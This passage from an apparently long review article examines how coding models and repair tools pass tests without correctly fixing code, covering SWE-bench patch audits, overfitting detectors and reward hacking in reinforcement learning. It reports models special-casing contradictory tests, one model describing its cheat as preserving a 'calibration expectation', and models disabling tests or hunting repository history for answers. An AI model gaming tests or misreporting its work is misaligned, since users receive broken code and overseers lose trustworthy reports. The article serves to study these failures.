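These narrow patches were deliberate. In 97% of the attempts counted as cheating, the conflict between the test and the description appeared in the model's written reasoning or a summary of it. GPT-5.6 Sol treated the wrong temperature as a special case and reported that it had preserved the tests' "calibration expectation". Kimi K3 broke the same rule about as often as Qwen but usually explained the conflict, so its users would at least have known about the problem.

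The cheating was partly due to the instructions, which did not say whether the description or the tests took priority. A model that treated acceptance as the main goal had some reason to fit the tests. Ozer and Nti therefore ran another 280 attempts with an added instruction to put the description first, leave a contradictory test failing and explain why. None of the seven models cheated, while the five that had done so before had cheated in 88% of the comparable attempts.

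The added text settled the priority, forbade changing the code to fit the test, and said that reporting a conflict was acceptable. Any of these parts may have produced the effect. A clear instruction may also work less well on larger tasks, since GPT-5 passed more than half of the contradictory repository tasks under the strict prompt in ImpossibleBench. The good results of the two Claude models come from tiny programs, so they are not directly comparable with the rates for older Claude models on SWE-bench.

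### Test results as a training reward

A model can also learn to satisfy tests during training, when developers use test results as the reward in reinforcement learning. Suppose a model makes eight attempts to fix a bug. One is a correct repair, and three just return the values the tests expect. All four pass and receive the same reward, so the update makes the wrong patches more probable along with the correct one. Rewarding any formula that made 24 helped in the card game because the program could reliably check whether an answer was right. A test suite cannot check code that reliably, so it may reward wrong answers as well.

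Baker and colleagues (2025), cited by Ahmed and colleagues, found that reinforcement learning on repository repairs can lead a model to disable tests instead of fixing the code. Zhao and colleagues add that the behaviour carried over to other kinds of task. They also summarise two studies from 2026. In one, further reinforcement learning raised the rate of such exploits from 0.6% to 13.9%. In the other, cheating in 1% of the supervised fine-tuning examples caused severe cheating during later reinforcement learning.

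*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) reports that nearly every model tested on hard, unseen problems searched places such as the repository's history for the answer, even though the researchers had removed the answer. Gui interprets this as a habit the models learned in training environments where the answer was available. This is plausible, but the experiment observed only the finished models, not their training.

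## Audits of patches that had passed

Most scores for coding agents depend on a benchmark's own tests, which the agents normally cannot read. These tests can be too weak, too strict or badly run. Researchers check them by auditing patches that the benchmark has accepted. They run more tests on the patches, or compare how each patch and the developer's fix behave. People then judge whether the failures and differences are real faults.

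Auditors can compare a patch with the developer's fix, which does not yet exist when someone reviews a new patch. They can run the program with each change on the same input and look for different results, which engineers call differential testing. A difference does not prove that the patch is wrong, because the program may not have to handle that input.

### Audits of older repair tools

In 2015, Qi and colleagues re-ran archived patches from early generate-and-validate tools. According to Wu and colleagues' account of the audit, some patches had never passed the intended tests, and some test set-ups had checked only a weak sign of the right output. The tests for the programming language PHP used the patched PHP interpreter to help determine whether it had passed.

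Other patches passed the tests but broke the program. According to the summary in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025), most of the plausible patches only deleted the functionality that contained the bug. Deleting a feature lets a patch pass when the feature fails one test and no other test needs it. In another 2015 audit, Martinez and colleagues read 84 plausible patches for Defects4J bugs and judged only 11 correct.

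People can also disagree or make mistakes when they judge patches. Wu and colleagues describe a study in which 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches, with five developers per patch. All five agreed on only 118 (62%). In another study, researchers generated new tests for 257 patches that earlier work had labelled correct, and 16 behaved differently from the developer's fix. On closer inspection, ten of those 16 had been mislabelled, and the other six differences were false alarms.

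### Wider tests and PatchDiff

Wang and colleagues audited 877 patches that SWE-bench Verified had accepted from three agents (CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands). SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developer changed while fixing the issue, so a patch can pass even if it breaks something that another file tests. The researchers first ran all the project's test files, and 68 patches (7.8%) failed. They did not count failures that concerned only coding style, such as stray spaces at the end of a line.

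They then used their tool, PatchDiff, to look for faults that the wider tests had missed. PatchDiff has a language model compare a patch with the developer's fix and write a test that passes on one but fails on the other. Because some tests give different results from run to run, PatchDiff runs each one 20 times on both versions and keeps it only if one version passes every time and the other fails at least once. PatchDiff found differences in 260 of the 877 patches, and 215 of those had passed the wider tests.

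One example comes from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. When a setting was switched off, SymPy could not create any point, because a check wrongly treated the coordinates as imaginary numbers. The developer corrected the check, but CodeStory's patch skipped it whenever the setting was off, so SymPy also accepted points with imaginary coordinates.

| Point, with the setting off | Right result | Original code | Developer's fix | CodeStory's patch |
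|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | Point created | Error | Point created | Point created |
| (*i*, 1) | Error | Error | Error | Point created |

Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 right, and could not decide about the other 51. Half of the wrong patches solved the reported problem but broke something else, and six solved it only for some inputs. The wider tests had already caught 11 of the 22.

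The undecided cases mostly involved details that the issue left open. In one, a user could not save a figure made with Matplotlib, a plotting library. CodeStory's patch let the user save and reload the figure, but the reloaded figure no longer had its canvas, the object that draws it. The developer's fix kept the canvas available. The issue did not specify whether the canvas had to be kept, so neither the agent nor the auditors could know.

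The undecided patches have a large effect on the estimated share of wrong patches. The wider tests had also rejected 23 patches in which PatchDiff found no difference. If the 77 inspected patches are typical of the 260, the share of accepted patches that are wrong is

$$\frac{\frac{22}{77}\times 260 + 23}{877} \approx 11\%.$$

Wang and colleagues estimate that such patches inflated the agents' scores by 6.4 percentage points on average (6.2 in the paper's abstract). This estimate counts every undecided patch as acceptable. If all the undecided patches were wrong, 73 would replace 22 in the formula, and the share would be about 31%. Either figure could be too low, since some wrong patches may have passed both checks.

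The audit also found faults caused by extra code, unlike the deletions of 2015. In 21 of the 77 inspected patches, the difference came from something extra in the agent's patch, and in only four from something missing. Extra code can be sensible, for example when it handles an unusual input, but it caused 8 of the 22 wrong patches. One patch for Django, a web framework, fixed the bug but also repeated a line that added an item to a list, so every item appeared twice.

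### Misread logs and missing tests

An accepted patch may even have failed one of the benchmark's own tests. SWE-bench uses a program to read the tests' text log and identify which ones passed. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that this program made many mistakes. For instance, some Django tests print their name on one line and a description followed by "ok" on the next. The program recorded the description as the name and missed the real test.

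Yu and colleagues corrected the program, which changed the list of required tests for 271 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 164 of the 300 in SWE-bench Lite, another selection of SWE-bench tasks. With the corrected lists, 79 accepted patches in Verified and 64 in Lite turned out to be wrong.

The researchers also had GPT-4o write additional tests. When a patch and the developer's fix gave different results, two of the researchers checked whether the original tests had been too weak. In one task, a function that fits a curve to data had to cope with missing values. The benchmark tested only data with values missing from both *x* and *y*. IBM's agent removed the missing values from each list separately and raised an error if the lengths then differed. Its patch passed the benchmark's test but failed when only *x* had a missing value.

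Yu and colleagues found weak tests in 26 Verified tasks and 23 Lite tasks. Agents had produced 584 accepted patches for those Verified tasks, and 92 of them failed their new tests. For the Lite tasks, 170 of 599 failed. OpenAI had paid 93 software developers to screen the Verified tasks, but the screening evidently missed some gaps in the tests.

The two corrections changed the rank of 11 of the 45 agents on the Verified leaderboard and 18 of the 44 on the Lite one, though the scores changed little. Amazon's agent had led Verified with 55.0%, ahead of devlo with 54.2%. Amazon's agent lost seven patches and devlo lost three, which left both at 53.6%. Agents with such close scores can change rank after a small correction, much as models with similar scores did after small changes to their prompts.

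The method can find weak tests only for tasks that at least one agent appeared to solve, because it needs an accepted patch to compare with the developer's fix. It also needs GPT-4o to generate an input that exposes a difference between the two. The true number of tasks with weak tests is therefore probably higher than the number found.

### Tests that reject valid patches

Adding tests can also cause correct patches to fail. Suppose an issue requires an error when a file is missing, and the developer's fix gives the message "File not found". A test that requires those exact words would reject a patch with the message "No such file", even though the issue didn't specify the wording.

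*SWE-ABS* ran into this problem when it strengthened the tests in SWE-bench Verified. Wu and colleagues report that the SWE-ABS team inspected all 500 tasks, found 53 with new tests tied to particular behaviour of the developer's fix, and revised or removed those tests. The strengthened suite then rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed before, or about 20%. Some of these patches may still be valid, because the inspection could have missed tests that were too strict. The figure of 53 counts tasks, so it does not show how many valid patches the new tests would have rejected before they were revised.

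OpenAI found tests of this kind in the original benchmark when it audited SWE-bench Verified in 2026. It selected 138 tasks on which its models' results had been inconsistent, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. Some tests demanded a particular implementation, and others checked requirements that the issue did not mention. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that at least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that reject correct solutions.

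That share applies only to the selected tasks, because OpenAI chose ones its models had trouble with. But it amounts to about 82 tasks, so at least 16% of the benchmark has such tests, even if the other 362 tasks have none. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

The same audit found that leading models had trained on some of the problems. This contamination tends to raise scores, while overly strict tests lower them, but the two errors need not cancel out. Strict tests can reward memorisation, because a model that has memorised the developer's fix can pass a test that requires an unstated detail, while a valid solution that a model works out itself may fail.

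SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark, adds requirements and interface details to its task descriptions to make them less ambiguous. It acknowledges that its tests could still reject valid alternative solutions, and OpenAI's 2026 audit found tests that do.

### Why the rates cannot be pooled

The percentages in these results have different denominators, so averaging them would not give a meaningful estimate of how often accepted patches are wrong.

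| Audit | What the share counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, all project tests | 68 of 877 accepted patches | 8% |
| Wang and colleagues, PatchDiff | 260 of 877 accepted patches, which behaved differently from the developer's fix | 30% |
| Wang and colleagues, inspection | 22 of 77 patches that behaved differently | 29% |
| Yu and colleagues, added tests | 92 of 584 accepted patches, all for tasks with known weak tests | 16% |
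| SWE-ABS, strengthened tests | 2,184 of 11,041 accepted patches | 20% |

The result of an audit depends on the check used, even when the patches are the same. Yu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both audited version 2.1 of OpenHands on SWE-bench Verified, where it originally scored 53.0%, or 265 accepted patches. The fall in its score under Yu and colleagues' corrections corresponds to 6 rejected patches. Wang and colleagues rejected 19 by running all the project's tests and flagged 72 with PatchDiff. None of these figures is an exact count of wrong patches, because the first two checks miss faults and the third also flags harmless differences.

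Older audits also report percentages that aren't directly comparable. In the study with 35 developers, two test generators together exposed faults in 51 of 189 patches (27%). In another study, generated tests exposed faults in 274 of 381 (72%). Wu and colleagues point out that the 189 patches included correct ones, while earlier researchers had already labelled all 381 as wrong. A test generator cannot expose a fault in a correct patch, so the first percentage would be lower even if the two methods worked equally well.

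In *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (September 2026), researchers had GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 try to repair 832 Defects4J bugs and inspected 812 of the results by hand. They classed 590 repairs as "hallucinations", which includes patches that do not compile, fail the tests, or pass but are wrong. Overfitting patches made up 16.38% of the 590 hallucinations, or about 97 patches.

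The share of passing patches that were wrong is much higher. The other 222 repairs were sound, so about 319 of the 812 must have passed the tests. The share of those that were wrong is

$$\frac{97}{97 + 222} \approx 30\%.$$

The researchers do not report this figure, but it follows from their definitions. The implied pass rate of 39% is within the range they measured across models and tasks.

Only 12 of the roughly 97 overfitting patches had a special rule aimed at the failing test. One was for a bug in JFreeChart, a charting library, where copying an empty data series caused an error. The developer rewrote the copying method to make a full copy of the series and its data. Claude added a special case for empty series and left the rest of the faulty method unchanged.

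The annotators judged every repair against the developer's fix and may have been too strict. For example, they labelled conditions as hallucinations when the developer's fix did not need them, even though extra checks can be harmless. Wang and colleagues left many such differences undecided. The 30% is therefore not directly comparable with the 11% estimated for agents on SWE-bench Verified.

### Automatic overfitting detectors

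Audits depend on the developer's fix, which does not exist when someone repairs a new bug. Researchers have therefore built detectors to recognise overfitting patches without that fix. Some check the code for suspicious features, some run more tests, and others use a model that is either trained on labelled patches or prompted to judge them.

*Unveiling Practical Shortcomings of Patch Overfitting Detection Techniques* (Williams, Avraam and colleagues, 2026) tested six detectors on the kind of patches repair tools ordinarily produce. Earlier evaluations had often combined patches from different experiments or added developers' fixes to increase the share of correct ones. Williams and colleagues used 819 patches from ten older tools, of which 84% were wrong, and 170 from RepairLLaMA, of which 63% were wrong. One detector crashed on more than half of the first set, so they left it out of the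 main comparison. The table shows results for three of the other five.

| Detector and method | Older tools: correct patches kept | Older tools: wrong patches rejected | RepairLLaMA: correct patches kept | RepairLLaMA: wrong patches rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM4PatchCorrect, language model | 45% | 87% | 37% | 77% |
| Invalidator, runs the program | 92% | 35% | 89% | 12% |
| Yang and colleagues, features of the code | 54% | 49% | 79% | 23% |

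LLM4PatchCorrect classified 80% of the older tools' patches correctly, the best result of the five detectors. But 84% of those patches were wrong, so a detector that rejected every patch would have scored higher. Invalidator accepted almost all the correct patches but also most of the wrong ones. On RepairLLaMA's patches, none of the detectors was clearly better than chance on a measure that accounts for both wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected patches.

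The detectors thus generalised poorly to patches from a language model. Yang and colleagues' detector relies on how natural the code looks. Williams and colleagues suggest that it accepted too many of RepairLLaMA's patches because language models write natural-looking code even when the code is wrong.

To see whether the detectors would save a developer any work, Williams and colleagues compared them with picking patches at random. If a bug has $N$ patches and $K$ of them are correct, a developer who inspects $n$ random patches finds at least one correct patch with probability

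$$1 - \frac{\binom{N-K}{n}}{\binom{N}{n}}.$$

If one of four patches is correct, inspecting two at random gives a 50% chance of finding it. Random selection beat the detectors in 71% to 96% of cases, depending on the detector. It is hard to beat because there are often few patches to choose from. In the experiment that supplied the older tools' patches, the median number of different patches per tool and bug was two after three hours. A developer can read both, whereas a detector may discard the only correct one. Detectors might be more useful for systems that produce hundreds of candidates per bug, but this comparison did not test that.

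A filter can help if it keeps enough correct patches. Wu and colleagues describe a test across ten repair tools that counted how often a tool's first-choice patch for a bug was correct. An older filter, PATCH-SIM, reduced the count from 176 to 127 because it discarded correct patches. A newer one, PRISM, raised it to 185 and reduced the number of patches a developer had to inspect before finding a correct one.

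### Current agents and older systems

An audit can prove that particular accepted patches from current agents are wrong, and show whether one agent's lead over another depends on weak tests. In the audit by Wang and colleagues, for example, LearnByInteract led OpenHands by 7.2 points, but the lead would be only 2.2 points without the patches that PatchDiff flagged. Many of those patches may be valid, so the true size of the lead remains uncertain.

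An audit of finished patches gives less evidence about why an agent failed. Wang and colleagues point out that agents on SWE-bench cannot read the benchmark's tests, so findings about older tools that searched for a way to pass known tests may not apply. An agent may have misunderstood the issue, or it may have fitted its patch to tests it wrote itself, as in the experiment by Ahmed and colleagues. To tell these cases apart, auditors would need a record of the agent's work as well as the patch.

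The agents audited by Wang and colleagues and by Yu and colleagues also date from 2024 or early 2025. Newer agents may make fewer mistakes, but they may also find more ways to pass a test without doing the task. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had this problem when it measured GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR counted cheating.

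The estimate is higher if runs in which the model cheats count as successes than if they count as failures. The two ends of METR's range differ by a factor of more than 20, while agents on SWE-bench differed by only a few percentage points. When cheating is common, the rule for counting it can matter more than the difference between two models.

None of these audits can be compared directly with translation-style repair. Recoder's share of wrong patches was 42% on the older Defects4J bugs, while Wang and colleagues estimated 11% for the three agents. But Recoder worked on Java bugs with known locations and visible tests, while the agents worked on Python repositories and were given neither the locations nor the tests. The labels also differ, because the 11% counts every undecided patch as acceptable.

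The patches that Williams and colleagues collected allow a fairer comparison, because RepairLLaMA and the older tools worked on bugs from the same benchmark. Of these patches, 63% of RepairLLaMA's were wrong, compared with 84% of the older tools'. However, the tools had different limits: each of the ten older tools had up to eight hours, while RepairLLaMA wrote up to 20 patches per bug. The percentages also count patches, not bugs, so a bug with dozens of wrong patches is counted dozens of times. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining either, because the older tools were traditional repair tools and RepairLLaMA had been fine-tuned for repair.

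A controlled test would run a translation-style system and a current agent on the same new bugs, with the same information and number of attempts. Reviewers would then judge each patch against the stated requirements without knowing which system had written it.
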